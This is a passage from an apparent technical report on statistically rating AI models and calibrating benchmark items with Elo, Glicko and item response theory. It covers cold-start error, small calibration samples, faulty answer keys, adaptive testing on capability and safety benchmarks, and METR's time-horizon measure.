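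The item's urn changes in the opposite direction, which links the errors in the two ratings. To remove most of this link, the algorithm sometimes rejects a proposed change. The probability of rejection depends on how likely the two urns were to produce different colours before and after the change. The algorithm also corrects for adaptive selection, which made the spread of Elo ratings grow without limit when item difficulties changed too.

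The researchers proved that, with these corrections, the number of green balls follows a binomial distribution in the long run, subject to a fixed total across all urns. With 100 balls, a rating near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about 0.2 logits, or 35 points. The simulated game makes the rating noisier than an Elo rating that converged at the same speed, which would have a standard error of about 25 points.

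An urn of 100 balls is also very slow to place a new model. The first surprising result moves the rating by one ball, or 7 points, whereas Glicko moves it by 175. A model with an ability of 4 logits needs 98 green balls. If its urn starts with 50, it needs at least 48 items to get there, and usually many more because the urn doesn't change when the real and simulated results agree.

*Warming Up The Cold Start* (Gergely, van der Maas and colleagues, 2023) makes the step size depend on the rating's recent movements. The steps grow when the rating drifts steadily in one direction and shrink when it is fairly stable. In simulations, ratings under this version moved away from their starting values faster than under the original, responded better to sudden changes in ability and were more accurate overall. But a drift is visible only after several results. For a model with five results, a wide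 starting deviation is more useful because it makes the first step large.

### Errors outside the deviation

The deviation covers chance in the results and, in Glicko, independent uncertainty about each item, but not errors that many items share. Suppose a model takes 100 matched items, each with a deviation of 100 points. If the errors in their difficulties are independent, they largely cancel, and the model's deviation rises only from 35 to 36. If the same mistake affects all the difficulties, the errors don't cancel, and the real standard error is about 106 points, but Glicko still gives 36.

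Assuming the wrong curve causes a similar problem. If every item has a discrimination of 0.5 and the formula assumes 1, a model whose true ability is 200 points above the items will settle at a rating 100 points above them. Adding more items of the same difficulty shrinks the deviation without correcting the rating. Testing the model on items with a wide range of difficulties can expose the mistake, because its pass rate will fall more gradually as difficulty increases than the formula predicts.

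When results depend on each other, Glicko's rating deviation is too small, even if the rating is right on average. *DataTrace*'s 128 results come from two attempts at each of 64 tasks, spread across 13 software environments. Glicko's formula treats the results as independent and gives a deviation of 46 points. If both attempts at a task always ended the same way, the correct deviation would be 64 points. An agent that can't handle one environment may also fail most of the tasks in it, which would make the correct deviation larger still.

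Kwok and colleagues allow for this by calculating separate confidence intervals with the results grouped by environment. These intervals distinguish strong agents from weak ones but overlap for neighbours in the ranking. Kimi K3 (1532) and Claude Sonnet 5 (1524) are one win apart.

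## Estimating item difficulty from few models

The cold-start problem is usually harder to solve for items than for models, because a model can attempt thousands of items in a day, but only a limited number of models exist to attempt each item.

The table shows the best precision to expect under the Rasch model if the AI models' abilities are already known and have a standard deviation of one logit. The average item's difficulty equals the average model's ability. The hard item is 3 logits, or about 520 Elo points, harder than the average item, so about 7% of models pass it.

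| Models in the sample | Standard error, average item | Standard error, hard item | Chance that no model passes the hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 110 points | 205 points | 42% |
| 30 | 70 | 130 | 12% |
| 100 | 38 | 71 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 22 | 0% |

Large human exams are typically in the bottom row of the table or better, and AI item banks are mostly in the rows above it. Measuring a strong new model also requires hard items, whose difficulty estimates have larger errors.

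### Dozens of models, thousands of items

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) estimated four values for each of 41,871 items from the results of 12 AI models. Its four-parameter model (4PL) extends the 3PL with an upper limit on the pass rate, for items that even very strong models sometimes fail. That makes about 167,000 item values from at most about 500,000 results, or three per value. When the researchers refitted the data on random subsets of the items, the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 models took every subset, so this check can't show whether 12 other models would have produced similar difficulties.

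In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how well such fits recover known values. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial results under three IRT models, and fitted those results with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network of the type that Zhou and colleagues use. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that scaled up could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Both problems are common in AI evaluation, so switching to software that can handle a large benchmark doesn't make up for a small sample of models.

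Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites the study's warning that item values are estimated poorly from 30 test-takers, and its advice to check the estimates by simulation. In such a check, an evaluator fits the real results, uses the fitted values to generate artificial results for the same number of models, refits those, and compares the two sets of values. Bulut simulated leaderboards of coding agents with roughly 27 or 54 runs each, and the estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Because the simulated difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, even this high correlation leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits, or 70 Elo points.

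### Related models

A sample of models contains less independent evidence than its size implies. Bulut analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Those runs included only 77 different disclosed models, and 39 of the runs used the same scaffold. Of the 192 models in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 came from one developer, Alibaba.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If N models come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ after allowing for ability, the sample is worth about

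N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With families of 12 and a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 192 is worth about 45. Both of those figures are invented, and the real correlation will vary from item to item.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had correct-answer patterns with a correlation of 0.8 or more, but they still consider the effective number of independent models to be below 114. Some evidence suggests that this dependence between models is manageable in large samples. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recalculated the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 multiple-choice questions for 122 models, leaving out one developer's models at a time. The values stayed relatively stable, so no single developer's models determined the results, but models from different developers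 may still share training data and therefore mistakes.

### Items that no model has passed

Of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, 27 were not solved in any of the 166 runs. Failures alone put a lower bound on an item's difficulty but no upper bound, just as a perfect record does for a model's ability. Suppose 20 models with an ability of 0 all fail an item. If its difficulty were below 1.8 logits, the chance of all 20 failing would be less than 5%. The higher the difficulty, the better it fits the results. Eighty more failures by similar models would raise the bound to 3.5 logits but would still not show how far the item was beyond the models' ability.

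Before fitting, researchers usually remove items that all the models solved or all failed. Bulut's 2PL fit used only the 473 tasks that some runs solved and others didn't, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every item with uniform results across models. This loses no information for comparing the models in the sample, but the removed items may be the most useful ones in the bank for measuring the next model.

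The alternative is to keep these items and use a prior to give them finite difficulties. In the example with 20 failures, a normal prior with mean 0 gives the item a difficulty of 2.1 logits if its standard deviation is 1, and 3.2 logits if it is 2. If a new model then passes half of a large set of such items, its rating will be about 180 points higher under the second prior, even though the results are the same.

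### Discriminations that shrink on a second look

Discrimination is even harder to estimate than difficulty. If every model above some ability in a small sample happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination goes to infinity. An evaluator who builds a short test from the items with the highest estimated discrimination will therefore pick many whose estimates are high only by chance.

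Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and fitted a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. AdvBench, like HarmBench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Kept without regularization | Kept with regularization |
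|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Regularization here means adding a prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, which combines difficulty and discrimination. The priors left most item values unchanged and mainly restrained the extreme ones.

Under the 2PL, a rating's standard error is inversely proportional to the items' discriminations. If the second half's values are right, an evaluator using a test made of those 25 AdvBench items would underestimate the standard error, getting less than a third of its true size without regularization and about two thirds with it.

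### How a new model's error enters the bank

The errors described so far come from the models used for calibration. A new model's starting rating adds another error if the evaluator updates the item ratings along with the model's, because each point the model gains is then subtracted from an item's rating.

Suppose a model whose true level is 1900 starts with a rating of 1500 and passes an item correctly rated at 1700. At a rating of 1500, the model's predicted chance of passing is 24%, so with K set to 32 the item loses about 24 points. At 1900, the predicted chance would have been 76%, and the item would have lost about 8. The error in the model's rating has therefore left the item's rating about 17 points too low. A fail would have caused the same error, because the item would have gained about 8 points instead of 24.

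Elo ratings always add up to the same total, so when a model climbs 400 points, the items lose 400 points between them. In a bank of 100 items, that is an average of 4 points each, with most of the loss on the items the model took first. If ten strong models in a row start 400 points too low, the average item loses 40 points. An eleventh model with the same ability as the first will then get a rating about 40 points lower, and progress will look slower than it was.

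*A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* (Park, Cornillie and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that item difficulties estimated with Elo became reliable with 200 learners. Learners join a practice system in no particular order of ability, so some starting ratings are too high and others too low, and the resulting errors in item difficulty partly cancel. Flagship AI models tend to arrive in rising order of ability, so the errors add up.

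Glicko limits this error by giving less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. If the item's rating deviation is 50 points and the new model's is 350, the model's pass lowers the item's rating by about 7 points, when it should have lowered it by 3.

Estimating all the models and items together in a batch fit avoids the problem because it doesn't use the new model's starting value. But each refit can change the item difficulties, and therefore the ratings of models that have taken no new tests. This happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores reordered the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If a developer has committed to act at a rating of 1500, a refit can move an old model across that threshold.

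### Frozen difficulties and anchor items

The simplest protection is to calibrate the item bank once and then keep the item parameters fixed. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran nine reference models on each item 40 times, fitted a Rasch model, and held the resulting difficulties fixed when rating new models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) holds each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor fixed, so that ability estimates from different periods are on the same scale.

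Forty runs per model make the average pass rates precise, but the estimate of an item's difficulty still depends on only nine models. If the Rasch model were exactly right and all nine models had abilities close to the item's difficulty, the 360 runs would give that difficulty a standard error of about 18 points. In practice, models do better or worse on some items than their overall ability predicts. If these differences have a standard deviation of one logit for each model and item, their average over nine models still has a standard error of about 58 points, however many times each model repeats the item.

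Freezing makes these errors permanent, though independent errors largely cancel when a model takes many items. Even for hard items calibrated on 30 models, as in the first table, independent errors widen the standard error of a new model's rating by only about 7%. Errors that many items share are more serious. If a prior has pulled all the hard items' difficulties down, every strong model's rating will be too low. If answers leak onto the internet, the items become easier while their official difficulties stay the same, and later models' ratings will be too high.

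A frozen bank also covers only a limited range of ability. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They acknowledge that the bank may have too few suitable items to precisely place a model whose ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models.

An evaluator can add harder items without disturbing the scale by testing models on them alongside anchor items, which are old items whose difficulties stay fixed. If a model passes 25 of 50 anchors, all rated 1700, its rating is 1700. If it also passes 30% of a large batch of new items, their typical difficulty is about 1850. According to Wang and colleagues, Habba and colleagues (2026) use fixed anchors to add new datasets and models without recalibrating the old ones.

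The model's rating from 50 anchors has a standard error of about 49 points, and any error in it shifts the difficulty estimates of all the new items together. Using several models reduces this error, but each must take the anchors as well as the new items, which takes a long time when an item is a day-long task. Leaked anchors are a worse problem because adding models doesn't average out their effect. If a fifth of the anchors have leaked, every model exposed to the answers gets a rating about 70 points too high, and the new items will look about 70 points harder than they are. Later models that pass these items without leaked answers will then get too much credit.

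Models can also link sets of items that were calibrated separately. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrates each subset of a benchmark on its own, then rescales the results so that the models' abilities have the same mean and standard deviation on every subset. This needs no anchor items, but the same models have to answer every subset. Once a developer withdraws an old model, nobody can run it on new items, so it can't be used to link them to earlier ones.

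### Faulty answer keys

When an item's answer key is wrong, a strong model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the item looks very hard. Suppose 5% of the items have wrong keys and every model fails those. A model whose rating equals the items' difficulty passes 47.5% instead of 50%, which lowers its rating by 17 points. A model rated 400 points higher passes 86% instead of 91% and loses 79 points. Wrong keys therefore make the gap between strong and weaker models look smaller than it is.

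Land and Bikel used the four-parameter logistic model (4PL) to test for items whose answer keys may be wrong. They fitted two curves to each item, one on which very strong models always match the key and one on which they never do. If the second curve fits better, models' answers tend to differ from the key more often as ability rises, and the item is listed for review. They applied the test to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and some that ask which of several responses is best. One item's key marked as best an answer about Japanese business etiquette saying that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

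About 81% of the 874 items the method flagged had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made these judgements by weighing assessments from several strong models, so the judgements are not independent of the disagreement the method detects. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but strong models may still make the same mistakes.

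Finding faulty items also depends on the size of the sample. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models, keeping the same range of ability:

| Models | Wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

New, very hard items are the most difficult to check. If every model fails an item, the key may be wrong or the item may be too hard. A hard item can produce the same results as one with a wrong key when weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for someone to read the item, not as grounds for changing the key.

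Matching wrong keys can also indicate a problem with the model. In Land and Bikel's sample, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar systems. It may have trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The researchers couldn't inspect its training data to find out.

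An item can also be faulty when its answer key is right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 items from bAbI, an old set of reasoning puzzles with questions such as which animal a wolf named Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups based on the models' results, and these groups matched the correct answers. The answer was almost always "wolf" in one group, always "sheep" in another, and mostly "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The results apparently depended on which animal a model tended to name as well as on its ability to reason.

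### Answer probabilities

Scoring answers only as pass or fail discards information that some models can provide. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right option a probability of 51% or 99%, and both count as a pass. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, uses these probabilities to calibrate items with fewer models. It treats a probability of 0.8 as a result of 0.8 in the 2PL and fits these results alongside ordinary passes and fails.

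In simulations with 100 items, errors in the item values fell in proportion to 1/√N as the number of models N grew, both with pass-fail results and with probabilities. Probabilities gave smaller errors at every N. Starting from 100 models with pass-fail results, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item values slightly more than adding 100 models with pass-fail results.

Adding a few models with only pass-fail results to 100 models with probabilities made the item estimates less accurate at first, because the fit gives noisy and precise results equal weight. The benefit of using probabilities also depends on how noisy they are, and the simulation assumed that they vary less than pass-fail results.

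In real MMLU results for 22 models, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on passes and fails than when based on the probabilities the models gave to the right answers. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 60% scores 1 if it is graded on its most likely answer, but 0.6 if it is graded on the probability. An evaluator who calibrates an item bank on probabilities and then scores a new model on passes and fails may therefore rate it too high.

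The method suits multiple-choice tests like WMDP better than CyBench, which has no answer options. Many developers also don't reveal their models' probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering doesn't give a simple probability for its answer.

### Publishing item-level results

Developers and evaluators already produce much of the data that calibration needs, but they often publish only an overall score, which doesn't help anyone estimate the difficulty of a particular item. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository for evaluation results, says the cost of collecting results for each item is often a bottleneck for IRT research. Its IRT analysis used 69 models for GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) and 55 for JudgeBench (350 items).

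*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing each item's content, the test conditions, the models' responses and their scores should be the norm. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

Item-level files also let outsiders catch recording errors. Bulut compared published pass rates with the underlying results and found two broken files among 168 runs on SWE-bench Verified. One run had a reported pass rate of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including that file in a calibration would have made all 500 tasks look harder.

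The main objection to publishing items and responses is that it makes it easier for the answers to end up in training data. The position paper argues that developers can filter out known items more easily than secret ones, and that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or delay publication. Filtering depends on developers' willingness to do it. The evaluators' measures would slow calibration but offer better protection.

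Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could pool results with less risk by sharing only tables of which model passed which item, with code numbers in place of item names. A Rasch or 2PL fit doesn't need the text of the items, so evaluators wouldn't have to reveal questions about pathogens or computer intrusion. They would still have to agree on scaffolds and scoring, and someone with access to the text would have to check the items that even the strongest models fail.

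## Choosing which items to give a new model

A calibrated bank can hold thousands of items, most of them too easy or too hard to reveal much about any one model. Evaluators can use far fewer items if they choose ones whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, but they need a rough estimate of that ability first.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much one item's result narrows the estimate of ability. Under the 2PL, it is

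I(θ) = a² × p × (1 − p)

where a is the item's discrimination and p is the chance that a model of ability θ passes it. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

An item with a discrimination, a, of 1 gives 0.25 units of information when its difficulty matches the model's ability. An item three logits easier, which the model has a 95% chance of passing, gives only 0.045 units, and so does an item three logits harder.

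When an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, the information it supplies is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item with a discrimination of 2 supplies four times as much as one with a discrimination of 1. But when the difficulty is more than about 1.7 logits from the model's ability, the item with the lower discrimination supplies more. Items with the highest discrimination are therefore a risky choice when the evaluator has only a vague idea of the model's ability.

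Guessing also reduces the information an item provides. When an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, guessing among four answer options lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15. The most informative four-option item has a difficulty about 0.3 logits below the model's ability.

### The adaptive procedure

Adaptive testing picks each item in light of the results so far. Zhuang and colleagues compare it to a binary search: if a model passes an item of difficulty 0.6 and fails one of 0.8, the next items should lie between the two. Because a model can fail an item it would usually pass, the test has to re-estimate ability after every result instead of simply closing a bracket. ATLAS, the system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, works like this:

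1. Set the ability estimate to 0, the middle of the scale, and give the model the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
2. Score the answer.
3. Multiply the prior by the likelihood of all the results so far, and take the average of the resulting distribution as the new estimate.
4. Calculate the information of every unused item at that estimate, and pick the next item at random from the best five.
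5. Stop when the standard error falls below a target, but not before 30 items or after 500.

Other systems differ in details such as how they choose the first item. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, draws it at random from the whole bank. In all these systems, evaluators must compare models by estimated ability rather than pass rate.

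If each item's difficulty matches the model's ability and its discrimination is 1, about 44 items give a standard error of 0.3 logits (52 Elo points), and 400 items give 0.1 logits. Doubling the discrimination cuts both item counts to a quarter.

The right target depends on the purpose of the test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, that took about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, wanted only the order of several models, so they stopped when they were 95% confident about each neighbouring pair. Their confidence that model i is better than model j is

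Φ((θ_i − θ_j) / √(SE_i² + SE_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE is a standard error. Two models far apart need few items under this rule, and two close ones may use up the whole budget.

### When the first estimate is far off

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new model's ability is 4, and the bank has a Rasch item at every difficulty. The model passes the first item, which has a difficulty of 0. The MAP estimate rises to 0.4, so the next item has that difficulty, and the model passes it too. After ten passes in a row, the estimate is only 2.5. The ten items supplied about as much information as three items matched to the model's ability.

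The standard error after these ten items is too small. The formula gives 0.76 logits because it uses the estimated ability, 2.5. At the model's true ability, the same items give a standard error of 1.19 logits. ATLAS requires at least 30 items, which prevents a test from stopping this early.

Evaluators can reduce this waste in several ways. The table shows roughly how many perfectly matched items the first five items are worth for this same model.

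| Choice of the first five items | Worth in matched items |
|---|---|
| Most informative, prior mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.7 |
| Fixed spread at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Most informative, prior mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 3 |
| Most informative, prior mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 4 |

With the wide prior, two passes move the estimate to 3.5, so the third item is already close to the right level. Balkır and colleagues start this way, using a prior centred on the median item with a variance of 25. A prior built on the model's predecessor does slightly better here, but only because its mean happens to be near the true value. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) suggests splitting a coding agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, then adding the two to predict an untested combination. This gives a starting value when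 a familiar model gets a new scaffold, but not when nobody has tested the model.

The fixed spread looks poor in the table, but it lets the evaluator run all five items at once, which saves time if each takes hours. A related approach is to choose items from a broad band of difficulty first and narrow the band later. *AgentCAT* (2026) reports that this quickly closed the gap between item difficulty and estimated ability during the first five questions. However, the examinees were simulated, and item difficulty can be close to estimated ability even when the estimate is wrong.

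An evaluator can also average each item's information over all the abilities that are still plausible, as *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. This reduces the advantage of items with high discrimination. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information at a single matched ability, but only doubles its average information over a wide range of abilities. Averaging doesn't correct a bad prior, though. With Rasch items and a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, the best first item still has a difficulty of 0. A model with an ability of 4 will pass it, and the evaluator will learn almost nothing.

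### Results with language models

Hofmann and colleagues call their method Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during training. They judged a short test by how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. The table shows the average error in the predicted rank.

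| Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, pass rate | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Choosing items well removes a large part of the error when a test has only ten. With 500 items, the choice hardly affects the error, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from using IRT to score the answers. Even then, however, ratings from adaptive selection fluctuated less than half as much from one checkpoint to the next as IRT ratings from random items. Adaptive selection also avoided items with wrong answer keys, because they tend to have low discrimination. In 100-item tests from MMLU, random selection included an average of 0.75 such items, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection.

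ATLAS drew its far larger calibration sample from a pool of more than 3,000 models. With a target standard error of 0.1, it used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole item bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The gain was smaller on WinoGrande, another commonsense test, where the average difference was 0.155 with 70 adaptive items and 0.167 with 100 random ones.

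A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average error of about 0.08, so the ratings on these two benchmarks were only about half as precise as the stopping rule implied. One possible cause is that adaptive selection favoured items whose discriminations had been overestimated.

Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to answers scored between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a translation. The expected score μ follows the Rasch curve, and the scores have variance k × μ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. They evaluated 21 models on five text-generation tasks, repeatedly set four models aside, and ranked those four with about 22 items each, or 2% of the full test. Agreement with the ranking from the full test was 0.75, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same number of random items gave 0.62, and a fixed set of highly informative items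 gave 0.71.

The method's confident calls on pairs were right 99% of the time, but it classed 51% of pairs as too close to call, when only 26% were ties on the full test. The 2% also leaves out the work of calibration, which outweighs the savings until about 70 further models have been tested on the same dataset.

### Short safety tests

Results on safety benchmarks are more mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly set aside a quarter of their models and predicted those models' full benchmark scores from a few items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% lower error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

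Random sampling catches up partly because an adaptive test uses its best items first, so later ones add less. It also helped that the target in this comparison was the average score on the whole benchmark. A random sample represents the benchmark fairly, while an adaptive test skips most items far from the model's level, so the results on those have to be inferred. Adaptive selection kept its lead longer on a composite of all eight benchmarks, where random sampling needed roughly 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

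Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out models had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, same number of random items |
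|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The result that used only six of 5,694 items was for ranking models that differ widely in how they respond to harmful requests. On WMDP, the only one of the six benchmarks that tests potentially dangerous knowledge, 78 adaptively chosen items did only slightly better than 78 random ones.

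On SafetyBench, about 556 randomly chosen items reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. The researchers had results for only 29 models on this benchmark, which left 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. With so few models, many items probably seemed good at separating strong models from weak ones only by chance, and the adaptive test would have tended to select those items.

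Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items before adopting adaptive testing, since choosing among items helps less when they all discriminate equally well. Their own results follow this rule only loosely. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafetyTests, where adaptive selection helped a lot, and more on HarmBench, where it didn't help at all. The HarmBench finding also differs from that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had more models and measured errors in the score instead of the ranking. An evaluator can't assume that adaptive testing will save as many items for one purpose as it did for another.

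### Models unlike the calibration sample

Most of these experiments split one pool of models at random, so the models used for calibration usually include close relatives of a held-out model. They may not include any close relatives of a new flagship model.

Two of the studies also ran harder tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and rated 322 later ones. With a target standard error of 0.1, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random. Holding out the whole Mixtral family raised it only to 0.091. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and ranked three from Mistral, Alibaba and Amazon. Average agreement with the full ranking was still highest for adaptive testing, at 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed item set and 0.58 for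 random items. But the fixed set put the three models in nearly the reverse order on both ways of scoring TruthfulQA. These averages are rough because three models form only three pairs.

Later models are not necessarily stronger than every earlier one, and neither experiment separately tested those that were. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all the items no calibration model passed get roughly the same top difficulty. A model stronger than the whole sample reaches those items quickly, and the procedure then cannot distinguish the hard ones from the very hard ones. They recommend refitting the item values regularly.

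Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found that methods relying on earlier models' results can lose their advantage over random sampling when a new model is much better than the earlier ones. Similarly, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a few real scores from a new model improved predictions of its other scores more than adding more old models did. It tested this on 27 models, using data from other models only if they were released earlier.

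Adding a few dozen random items to the adaptive ones is a sensible precaution for a frontier model. If the model's pass rate on the random items is far from what its rating predicts, the calibration doesn't fit that model, and the adaptive rating needs a wider margin of error than its standard error implies.

### Repeated use of the best items

A rule that always selects the most informative item gives many models the same few items. Every test in Fluid Benchmarking begins with the same question, and two models with the same pattern of passes and fails get identical tests. ATLAS reduces this repetition by choosing at random among five candidates. Its item exposure rate stayed below 12% on each benchmark, and the overlap between tests ranged from 11% to 23%.

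Those rates cover models of all abilities. Two frontier models of similar strength would probably share more items, because the same hard questions are the most informative for both and the bank has fewer hard questions than easier ones. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for items that a method selects predictably. If the item values are public, anyone can calculate which items a model of known ability will probably be given. Leaked items also distort scores more in an adaptive test than in a random one, because the 2PL gives the most weight to passes on sharp items, which the adaptive test uses most.

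Different models also get different items, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce. Ling and colleagues therefore recommend a complete log of each model's test.

### Long agentic tasks

Adaptive testing would be most valuable for agentic benchmarks, where each item is expensive to run, but these are also the hardest benchmarks to set it up for. Ge and colleagues estimate that running an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, and note that many major agentic benchmarks don't publish the task-level results needed for calibration.

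Some researchers try to get more information from each run. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses records of what earlier agents did during a task, as well as whether they passed. When calibration data were scarce, this recovered scores and rankings more accurately on four software benchmarks. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the length of a model's written reasoning. Among more than 80 open models solving mathematics problems, more capable models tended to reason at greater length, so length gave some extra information about ability. This method could underrate a new model that was trained to reason briefly.

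Luo and colleagues instead addressed the shortage of tasks by having AI agents write new ones. Their system targets levels of ability where several agents cluster but existing tasks supply little information. Each task is a software project with planted security flaws that the tested agent must find and repair. The researchers built 353 tasks and tested nine frontier models with two scaffolds. The best pairing of model and scaffold succeeded on 28% of the tasks. The adaptive method needed up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler selection methods to reach similar ability estimates. That reduction is much smaller than the 80–99.9% reported for short safety questions.

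Adaptive tests are also slow, because each choice must wait for the previous result. If each task takes four hours, running 20 in a row takes more than three days, while running them in parallel takes four hours. A reasonable compromise is to run small batches and re-estimate after each one, as Luo and colleagues do.

No selection rule can make up for a small bank. Suppose a bank has 40 tasks, the number in CyBench, each with a discrimination of 1, and difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4. For a model with an ability of 2, the ten best tasks give a standard error of about 115 Elo points, compared with about 166 for ten random tasks, so they are as informative as about 21 random ones. All 40 tasks give a standard error of 83 points, so a test with a target standard error of 52 points would use every task without reaching it. For a model at the level of the hardest task, the standard error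 with all 40 is about 110 points.

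## New models near the top of the item bank: METR's time horizons

METR's suite of software tasks is more than five times as large as CyBench, but in early 2026 it also became too easy for the strongest models. METR's first time-horizon estimates for three successive Claude models were very uncertain because the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge them.

### A rating in hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

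P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, β is the slope of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula is the 2PL with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR doesn't need results from earlier models to calibrate a task, because the difficulty comes from human times. Each model has its own slope, whereas in the usual 2PL each item has its own discrimination.

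The connection with Elo is easier to see without the logarithms:

P(pass) = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

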